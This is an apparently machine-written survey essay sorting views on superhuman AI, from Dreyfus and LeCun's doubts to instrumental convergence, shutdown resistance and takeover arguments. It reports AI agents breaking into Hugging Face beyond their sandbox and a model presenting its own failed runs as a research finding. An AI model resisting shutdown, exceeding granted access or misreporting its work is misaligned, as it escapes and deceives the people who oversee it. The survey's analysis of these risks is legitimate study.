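# Positions on superhuman AI: doubt, welcome, alignment, staged release and restraint

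## What the debate is about and how its positions are sorted

Superhuman AI is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans across most intellectual work. The people who study, build or regulate it disagree about whether it will arrive soon, whether it would be safe, and whether anyone should build it. Some expect an age of abundance, some expect human extinction, and many expect neither.

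The worry about superhuman AI is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Few AI researchers took this up. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that a handful of outsiders did most of the work on the subject before 2015, and that researchers who shared their concern often kept quiet for fear of looking like technophobes. In January 2015, a conference in Puerto Rico that Tegmark helped to organise produced an open letter on making AI beneficial, which more than 8,000 people signed.

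### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, but writers set different thresholds. Tegmark requires a match on any cognitive task. Morris (2026), in *VET*, a scheme for analysing public talk about AI, requires human performance or better on nearly all tasks. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, require only that a system can automate most of the tasks people do. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Some writers use the term for a system that outperforms the brightest individuals, others for one that outperforms all of humanity combined.

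Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. The word implies no moral approval, since a system that does what a fraudster intends is aligned with the fraudster.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes a future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs. Morris uses the term only for literal extinction, and uses "catastrophic risk" for the possibility that AI might harm large numbers of people, often because someone misuses it. The difference matters when people quote their personal probability of disaster, which they half-jokingly call p(doom). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gives 10 to 25 per cent in the list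 that Amadori and colleagues reproduce, but his figure includes intentional misuse, so it isn't directly comparable with an estimate for loss of control alone.

### The argument for concern

Nearly every position in the debate is a reply to one argument, which several authors put together over half a century. It begins with self-improvement. Good (1962), a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) presented the idea as a deduction. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better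 ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Only part of this follows from the definition. A successor might be only slightly better, and each further gain might be harder to achieve than the last, in which case progress would slow down. The rest of the argument depends only on systems being more capable than people, not on an intelligence explosion.

The goals of such a system are a separate matter. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. (Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other.) If Bostrom is right, we can't assume that a system will become kind as it becomes more intelligent. A later defence, *Arguing orthogonality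 published form*, likens the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, and makes it more precise by taking "intelligence" to mean efficiency, the ability to solve problems.

Whether someone accepts the thesis depends on what they mean by intelligence. Those who think that real intelligence includes moral insight, and that anyone who sees a moral truth will act on it, will reject the thesis, but those who mean only problem-solving will find it hard to deny. In either case, the thesis concerns what is possible in principle, not which goals developers are likely to produce with the methods they use.

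Very different goals can call for the same means. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that goal-seeking systems of almost any design would tend to protect and improve themselves, gather resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom gave this pattern its usual name, instrumental convergence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized his best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would make more paperclips with more metal, energy and computing power, fewer if someone rewrote its goal, and none if someone switched it off. So it has a reason to acquire resources and resist interference, even if it doesn't love power or fear death.

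This reasoning applies to systems that plan in pursuit of a lasting goal, and people disagree about how far AI systems fit that description. Critics also point out that a system may have a reason to preserve its goals without being able to do so. Human goals drift, and nobody has yet shown how to build a complex system whose goals do not.

None of this would do much harm if developers could give a system exactly the goal they had in mind. In Vice's interview *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives covered in vomit, with helicopters in pursuit. Bostrom's 2014 book calls this perverse instantiation, where a system satisfies the stated goal in a way its makers would have rejected. An instruction omits nearly everything the speaker takes for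 granted, and a more capable system can find more ways to follow it literally. Tegmark divides the problem into getting a system to understand human goals, adopt them, and retain them as it grows more capable. Progress on the first does not solve the other two, since a system might correctly predict what people want and still pursue something else.

Together, these steps imply that a superhuman system with a slightly wrong goal would compete with people for resources and probably win, even if it bore them no malice. The Singularity Institute, a research group that later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. It argued that the danger was indifference, because human survival requires scarce resources that an AI may have other uses for. People who accept the whole argument usually add that the error would be permanent,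 because a system able to outmanoeuvre its makers could also prevent them from correcting it.

### Five questions

The argument can fail at several points, and one can describe each position in the debate by its answers to five questions:

1. Will superhuman AI come soon?
2. Would it be safe, or good, by default?
3. Can engineers make it safe?
4. Does gradual release teach developers and society enough to keep up with the danger?
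5. Can people stop or slow its development, and should they?

A person's answer to one question limits their answers to the others. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is a century away has little reason to pursue the other four questions, and someone who expects it to turn out well by itself sees no need for alignment research or a pause. The table gives the typical answers for each position, though individual holders vary.

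| Position | Soon? | Safe or good by default? | Can engineers make it safe? | Does gradual release teach enough? | Stop or slow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far off, or the wrong worry | No, or beside the point | Too early to ask | Too early to ask | For today's products, with regulation | Not on these grounds |
| Stays under human control | Strong tools yes, upheaval no | Mostly, if institutions do their work | Yes, with ordinary safeguards | Yes | No |
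| Welcome it | Usually yes | Good, even if AI takes the lead | Little need | Little need | No |
| Solvable engineering problem | Quite possibly | No | Yes, with enough research | It helps | Only if research falls behind |
| Staged release | Quite possibly | No | Yes, partly by learning from use | Yes, with checks between steps | Hold back particular models |
| Stop or slow (example: Eliezer Yudkowsky) | Possibly, date unknown | No | Not in time | No, the first large failure may be the last | Yes |

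Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, fits his row unusually well. According to Morris's summary, he and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligent systems would form their own goals, could defeat humans in pursuit of them and would be too complex to control. In 2023 he had already called for shutting down AI development because he thought a pause would not be enough.

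People who hold the last three positions agree that superhuman AI may be near and that it would not be safe by default. They disagree about whether there is time to make it safe and whether the mistakes along the way will be small enough to learn from.

### Published classifications

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asks when superhuman AI will come and what it will mean for humanity, and sorts the answers into three schools. He thinks everyone must take all three seriously because each includes leading experts. Digital utopians, among whom he counts Google's co-founder Larry Page, think it will come this century or soon after and is almost certain to be good. Techno-skeptics think it is hundreds of years off, so they too see no cause for worry, though they and the utopians agree on almost nothing else. One skeptic, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, told Tegmark he was 100 per cent sure it would not happen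 in Tegmark's lifetime, and would not lower the figure to 99 when asked. Members of the beneficial-AI movement, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, think it could come this century and will go well only if safety research starts early.

Tegmark's chart has a fourth group, Luddites, who are convinced of a bad outcome and oppose AI, but he presents no one who argues for their view. This fairly reflected expert opinion in 2017, but not in 2023, when Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, signed an open letter asking for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments. Tegmark also puts everyone who favours safety work into one school, however much they differ about method. Jordan, in *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0*, complains that sorting everything into neat boxes makes the material easier to digest but narrows the project. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, thinks wealthy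 industrialists helped the movement grow, and that it did not arise spontaneously among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories.

Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sort by expected consequences and find three doctrines:

- dominance: the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise all its rivals cheaply, and will keep control of its own system;
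- extinction: humanity will lose control of superintelligence, and will die out or lose its power for good;
- replacement: AI will take over much of the work people do, without overturning the basic structure of the economy or the system of states.

"Replacement" here refers to tasks, not to the successor view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take over humanity's leading role, which the scheme leaves out. Amadori and colleagues add a question about power that the table above lacks. A believer in dominance thinks engineers can make superintelligence safe for its operators, and sees that as a reason to race. Whoever held such a system could also use it against their own government, a danger the paper calls "snap coups". The scheme is weakest in its replacement doctrine, which covers both people who expect slow progress and essays by Amodei and by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,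 who both expect very fast progress.

A third scheme, a taxonomy of counterarguments on an internet forum, instead starts from the argument for concern and lists the points where someone could disagree. "Fizzlers" deny that superintelligence is coming. "How-skeptics" deny that it could take over, and "why-skeptics" deny that it would be inclined to. "Solvabilists" expect a fix in time, and "anthropociders" would not mind humanity losing. This scheme divides the reasons for calm more finely than the other two and gives the successor view its own heading. But it covers only people who are not worried, so it leaves out those who want a pause and does not include staged release as a strategy.

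One reader of that list calculated that if it holds fifty counterarguments, each with a 1 per cent chance of being true, there is about a 39.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^50) that at least one is true. The calculation assumes that the counterarguments are independent, but many of them overlap, and the 1 per cent figure is arbitrary.

All three leave out critics who see the whole dispute as a distraction from harm that AI does now. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) gives these critics their own camp. It compares MIRI's warnings and the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for acceleration with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose concerns include surveillance, bias and the exploitation of workers. The paper closely reads one text per camp, so it can show how the camps reason but not how large they are. Morris sorts media narratives into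 hype, doom, denial and normalcy, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a two-by-two chart. Other researchers divide experts by whether they picture AI as a tool or as an agent.

### People who hold several positions, or change them

People don't fit neatly into any of these schemes. Amadori and colleagues cite Amodei under all three of their doctrines: for an essay on keeping democracies ahead in AI, for his probability of catastrophe, and for an essay on AI curing most diseases in a world that otherwise stays recognisable. Morris lists him under both hype and doom, along with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI. A person can consistently think that superhuman AI would probably go well, that it might kill everyone, and that the wrong government might get it first.

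Mixed views can also lead to a middling probability of disaster. Suppose someone gives even odds that superhuman AI arrives within thirty years, even odds that it would then be dangerous by default, and even odds that engineers would then fail to fix it. Together, these imply a one in eight chance of disaster. This person thinks disaster is unlikely without decisively rejecting any step of the argument, though one in eight is a far higher risk than most people would accept on a flight.

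Joint statements also make the positions harder to tell apart. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Morris notes that some signatories may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time.

Organisations also change position. When a think tank accused prominent people worried about AI of Luddism, the Future of Life Institute replied in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* that the beneficial-AI movement did not aim to slow down AI research. The institute, which Tegmark co-founded, later published the 2023 letter asking for a six-month moratorium, which is a slowdown, though far short of abolition.

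According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Hinton has suggested that optimists and pessimists are divided by temperament rather than technical disagreement, and he attributes his own concern to being "mildly depressed". Andreessen divides the pessimists into naive ideologues and opportunists who want regulation to shield them from competitors. Such explanations may be true of particular people, but they do not address the arguments themselves. Temperament also does not easily explain large changes of mind, such as that of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who put the probability of doom at 20 per cent in 2021 and at 80 per cent in 2023.

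## The view that superhuman AI is far off or the wrong thing to worry about

Some people dismiss the worry about superhuman AI because they think no machine could ever match the human mind. Others think a machine could, but not one built with the methods companies use today. Still others say that talk of superhuman AI distracts from the harm AI does now and helps the companies that sell it. The same person often makes two of these claims together, but they rest on different evidence. For example, an AI system's proof of a famous theorem is evidence against some doubts about present methods, but it is irrelevant to whether a hiring algorithm discriminates.

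### Arguments from principle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and again in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers at the time tried to write intelligence down as explicit rules for handling symbols. Dreyfus thought skilled people see at once what matters, as an experienced driver does on the road, and that this sense of relevance comes from having a body, long practice and things to care about. He argued that rules cannot replace it, because someone would need further rules for when each rule applies, and so on without end. He predicted that rule-based programs would stall on language and common sense, and for decades they did. His doubts about chess programs held up less well, and he lost to one in 1967. The best reply to Dreyfus is that his argument counts against one method. Neural networks learn from examples, without anyone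 writing down rules for them. Dreyfus himself came to think that they escaped part of his criticism.

John Searle's Chinese room argument (1980) holds that running a program cannot by itself produce a mind. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other symbols. The man's answers satisfy native speakers, but he doesn't know what the answers mean. Searle's premises are that a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, that this is not enough for meaning, and that minds grasp meaning. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, book and room. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and still know no Chinese.

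The dispute over whether machines understand hardly matters to the question of danger, because a system that understood nothing in Searle's sense could still design a virus. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument can't be used to predict what a machine can do.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued for a limit on what computers can do in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He relied on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct a true sentence that a system of axioms and mechanical rules cannot prove, provided the system is consistent and strong enough for arithmetic. Penrose argued that if a program F captured everything a human mathematician can establish, the mathematician could still see that F's Gödel sentence is true. F could not prove that sentence, so it would not capture everything after all. He concluded that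 human understanding depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

Penrose's argument is weakest where it says the mathematician "can see" that the Gödel sentence is true. The sentence is true only if F is consistent, so she would have to know that F, a program as complicated as her own mind, is consistent. F itself can prove that if F is consistent, the sentence is true. Unless people have some special access to their own consistency, they are no better placed than the machine. The argument also never ruled out the mathematical results of 2026, since a mechanical search would eventually reach any theorem that has a formal proof.

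Anyone who argues against superhuman AI on principle also has to explain the brain, a physical object with general intelligence. Searle accepted that brains are machines of a kind and that other machines might think if they had the right causal powers. Penrose proposed that quantum effects inside neurons are what computers lack, but few neuroscientists have agreed.

### Doubts about present methods

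The best-known technical sceptic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. After twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he raised about $1 billion for it. He criticises large language models (LLMs), which learn by predicting the next piece of a text.

LeCun holds that human-level intelligence requires a model of the physical world that can predict the effects of actions, and that text contains too little information about the world to provide one. For years he has supported this with a calculation. A leading LLM trains on roughly 10^14 bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves, carrying some two megabytes a second, have delivered about the same amount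 of data. He wants to build "world models" instead. Given the current state of its surroundings and a possible action, such a system predicts the next state in outline, without every visual detail, and chooses an action by comparing the predicted outcomes.

However, bytes are a poor measure of how much someone learns. Each frame of a video mostly repeats the previous one, and people blind from birth are no less intelligent than sighted people. LeCun concedes that learning from video has proved much harder than learning from text. Developers also no longer train their leading models on text alone, so a proof that text is insufficient would not establish the limits of those models.

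He has also argued that errors accumulate. If each word has a probability e of making an answer wrong, and no error can be undone, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer has about one chance in 22,000 of being correct. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that errors can't be undone fails wherever a model can detect and correct a mistake.

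LeCun's examples have changed over time. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots soon got this right. In April 2026 he told an audience that "AI sucks" and that systems fool people by manipulating language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In Seoul that October, he granted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He now points out that we still lack household robots and fully self-driving cars, even though a teenager can learn to drive in hours.

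In late November LeCun repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, as IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reports. In October 2025 he predicted that existing LLMs would be obsolete within five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun*. He expects something more capable to replace them, and his own company is trying to build it, so the forecast is less reassuring than it seems.

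Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks do well on problems similar to their training data and badly on others. He infers that they will stay unreliable unless engineers combine them with systems that manipulate symbols explicitly. Since August 2023 he has also predicted that generative AI will disappoint commercially. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published on 13 November, Marcus (2026) cites falling prices, fierce competition and scarce profits as confirmation. He admits that inflated valuations lasted much longer than he expected. But share prices are weak evidence of how intelligent AI is, since companies can lose money selling products that work.

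### Mathematics, puzzles and office work

In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not do five things by 2029, including cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had made it with the company's model Claude, directly in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the result the next day.

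Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives two reasons to consider it less important. He says that Claude needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, which a general intelligence would not have needed, and that the proof was an inelegant 250,000 pages long. Alpöge gave that page count as a joke, and Landymore puts the real figure at 60,000. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Marcus's point about guidance is sounder, but it shows only that Claude did not work alone, not that it cannot reason about unfamiliar problems. He could also fairly say that Lean is the kind of symbolic tool he has recommended.

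In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) place the proof among many AI results, including the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds of further solutions from OpenAI in October. They argue that a proof must give people insight, and that these proofs do not. That is a claim about what mathematics is for. A machine whose correct results nobody can follow is no less capable, and it is harder to supervise.

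In August, after OpenAI had solved ten major problems, the mathematician Timothy Gowers doubted that LLMs surpassed people in every aspect of mathematics. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) reasoned that if they did, such fast systems would have produced far more results. He warned that his assessment might soon be out of date, and the hundreds of solutions arrived two months later. They weaken his reason for doubt, but they don't show that LLMs surpass people in every aspect of mathematics.

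Puzzles are a cleaner test of how AI handles novelty. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out both the rules and the aim. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 99.9 per cent. That run used an adapter, as the software company MindStudio points out, while the older models in OpenAI's comparison had worked under less favourable conditions. In November's figures for the standard set-up, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. Even the lower score is a huge rise in eight months. ARC Prize calls the adapter result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautions that it does not prove general intelligence.

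AI has made slower progress on ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied Epoch's standard for employees, where 100 per cent means that a manager could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65 per cent in October. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with a text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Claude Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style but drew a chart too cluttered to read.

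A second round followed in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, and a system that cannot recognise good work has trouble correcting itself. The formula for accumulating errors may still apply to such work, where no program like Lean checks each step.

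Other tests give similar results. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave models office tasks with thousands of messy input files, and in June the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report that the best model scored 12 per cent on a benchmark of high-value professional work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI agent completes well enough for a paying client. The best score has risen from 2.5 per cent at the index's launch to 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

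It is easy to read too much into low scores on such tests, because test designers look for tasks that models fail and drop those they pass. Epoch, for example, removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Models will keep failing a test built this way until very late in AI's development. The trend in scores is better evidence, and scores are rising on both Epoch's tasks and the freelance index.

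So it is now hard to defend the claim that present methods cannot handle unfamiliar problems, but there is still good evidence that they are unreliable on loosely specified work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for work at a computer, and says its gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. LeCun's doubt about the physical world remains largely unanswered, because hardly any of these tests involve it.

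A system can do damage without being reliable, or intelligent by LeCun's standard. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun blames the break-in on badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, and says the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If he is right, developers need better containment even for systems he considers a dead end.

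### Overpopulation on Mars

Even if superhuman AI is decades away, it does not follow that people should ignore it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was making an argument about priorities, though people often hear it as a forecast. He meant that work on a remote problem takes effort away from present ones, and that people will have time to deal with the remote problem when it comes closer.

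That last assumption concerns lead time. If superhuman AI is T years away and making it safe takes P years, people can wait T − P years before starting. Ng's advice is then sound for forty years if T is fifty and P is ten, but for only five years if T is thirty and P is twenty-five. Nobody knows either number, so a cautious planner would use an early estimate for T and a high one for P, and would want to know what sign will show that it is time to start.

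A better argument for waiting is that early work may be useless. The computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing safety mechanisms for AGI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes him and answers that researchers have already produced a good deal of work on the subject. The number of publications does not show that any of them will help. The survey sorts sceptical arguments by "mistaken thinking" from the outset, so it is more useful for finding those arguments than for judging them. Littman's objection has nonetheless lost force, because researchers can now experiment on capable systems.

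The survey also repeats a reply to the Mars comparison, which is that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. On this view, a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

Ng remains wary of hype. In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), he complains that companies lower the bar for AGI so they can claim to be close to it, which misleads students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments. He proposes a test in which a judge spends several days training a computer or a skilled professional for a job online, giving feedback, and then compares their work. Epoch's results suggest that current models would often fail. But proposing a test that companies could enter now suggests that Ng sees AGI as a much nearer prospect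 than he did when he compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He says that a system which passed the test would be "incredibly valuable".

### Distraction and hype

Critics who call superintelligence a distraction argue that talk of it can draw public attention away from harm AI could do today, such as hiring software rejecting qualified applicants. Their argument does not depend on when superintelligence might arrive. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also argue that the technology is oversold, both by people who predict doom and by people who predict abundance. The AI Now Institute, in *Artificial Power* (2025), describes AGI as a mythology that companies use to excuse present harms and to put off questions about who holds power.

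Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the distraction argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they advocate self-regulation, allows companies to frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for later developments. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from real harm now. If the argument is right, attention to bias, privacy and misinformation will shrink when concern about extinction grows.

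Swoboda and colleagues find the evidence for the first premise thin. They argue that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI investment, to $25.2 billion, and may also explain the growing fear of extinction. Many academics, as well as executives, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. (Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the prediction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants who read about catastrophic risk worried more about catastrophe and no less about immediate harm. This answers the claim about public opinion but leaves open what happens to legislators' time and funders' money, which are more limited than a reader's capacity to worry.

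LeCun, unexpectedly, disputes the claim that such talk serves the companies. He told Forlini that executives who say AI could kill everyone are running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both sides may be right, since a warning that frightens the public can still persuade investors that a product is powerful.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that a group of overlapping ideological movements inspired the pursuit of AGI and inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. They call the group TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them hope to transcend human limits or give great weight to the far future. The thesis is most useful for explaining why people who warn that AGI could end humanity also founded companies to build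 it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report critics' replies that the thesis lumps together distinct ideas and that the case for preventing a catastrophe does not depend on who first made it. The thesis is more relevant to the question of who decides which risks count. Bristow and colleagues describe a related complaint that affluent, highly educated white men have mostly made that decision.

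The distraction argument depends partly on a view about probability. Critics can show that talk of superintelligence does harm by pointing to its effects, but to conclude that people should stop, they must also hold that the danger is too small or too speculative to justify that harm. According to Bristow and colleagues, the probability of the danger is arguably one of the root disagreements between the two camps. One camp expects that uncontrollable systems will eventually be possible, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future.

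That disagreement would matter less if the same measures addressed both sets of concerns. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps distrust the companies, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. A law that makes developers liable for damage, or gives outside auditors access to their systems, could help with both discriminatory and dangerous models. But the overlap is limited, because testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons will not reveal that a hiring tool turns away qualified women, and time auditors spend on one problem is not available for the other.

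## The view that AI will stay under human control

Many people who expect AI to become very capable doubt it will escape human control. Some think engineers can leave out the motives that would make a machine dangerous. Others expect laws, professional habits and slow-moving organisations to limit what AI can do in the world. Several technology executives say companies have too much to lose by being careless. Most people who hold this view also assume that humans could switch off a machine that misbehaved.

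### Machines without ambition

LeCun accepts that machines will eventually surpass people, but he thinks they will remain tools. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans want survival and status because they evolved as competing social animals, and machines have no such history. Bostrom could agree with this much, since under his orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not imply any particular goal.

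The disagreement is about whether having any goal gives an AI a reason to preserve itself. In 2015 an interviewer reported that LeCun, then Facebook's head of AI research, thought an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this view with Omohundro's argument that staying in operation helps with almost any task. It quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

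LeCun proposes a design he calls objective-driven AI, which he outlined in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system uses a world model to predict the outcomes of possible plans, assigns a cost to each outcome, and carries out the plan with the lowest total cost. Some costs measure progress on the task. Others are guardrails that engineers build in permanently, such as a very high cost for a kitchen robot swinging its arm while holding a knife near someone. A chatbot learns restraint from training examples, and a cleverly worded request can get around it. LeCun thinks his design would be easier to control because it checks every plan against the guardrails before acting.

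Engineers would still have to write objectives that cover everything people care about, and the system would look for the plan that best meets those objectives, including plans nobody had thought of. The guardrails would also depend on good predictions, since a rule against injuring people can't prevent an injury the system fails to foresee. LeCun compares the task to writing laws, which societies have done for thousands of years. But legislators can usually amend a law after someone finds a loophole, and the people looking for loopholes are no cleverer than they are.

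Nobody has built a highly capable system to LeCun's design, so the design can't show that present systems are safe. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, defended present methods in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), where they put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1 per cent. They point out that most children turn out reasonably well even though parents cannot see inside a child's brain or edit it, whereas developers can read and change every number in a neural network and rerun the same situation thousands of times. Developers train the network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all those numbers slightly to improve the system's score. Belrose and Pope infer that a secret plot would not survive training, because the parts of the network that maintained it would add nothing to the score and training would repurpose them to raise it. They also think a model learns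 human values early, before it is capable enough to deceive anyone, because human writing is full of moral judgements.

However, reading the numbers is much easier than understanding them. Gradient descent also responds only to what a system does in training, so a tendency that makes no difference there may survive. How often that happens is an empirical question. If training shapes systems easily, careless training will easily give them bad tendencies. This kind of training produced the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

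### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base their confidence on institutions rather than on AI's inner workings. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. "Normal" does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

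The essay *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that the effects of AI will take decades because a technology has to pass through several stages. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and only then do people and organisations adopt the products and rearrange their work around them. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each stage. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with AI, and later adaptation might bring extreme personalisation.

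Each stage has its own limits on its speed, and a better model does not remove those on later stages. The essay describes a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. After such an experience, hospitals will be slow to trust the next tool. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on any given day. On this view, society has many chances to intervene because AI does good or harm only when someone deploys it.

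The essay also separates capability, which is how well a system performs tasks, from power, which is the ability to change one's environment. A model may have the capability to run a power station, but it has no control over the station until someone connects it. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but far more power, because they have better tools. On this account AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between AI and people who have AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI alone would be more intelligent than people who have it.

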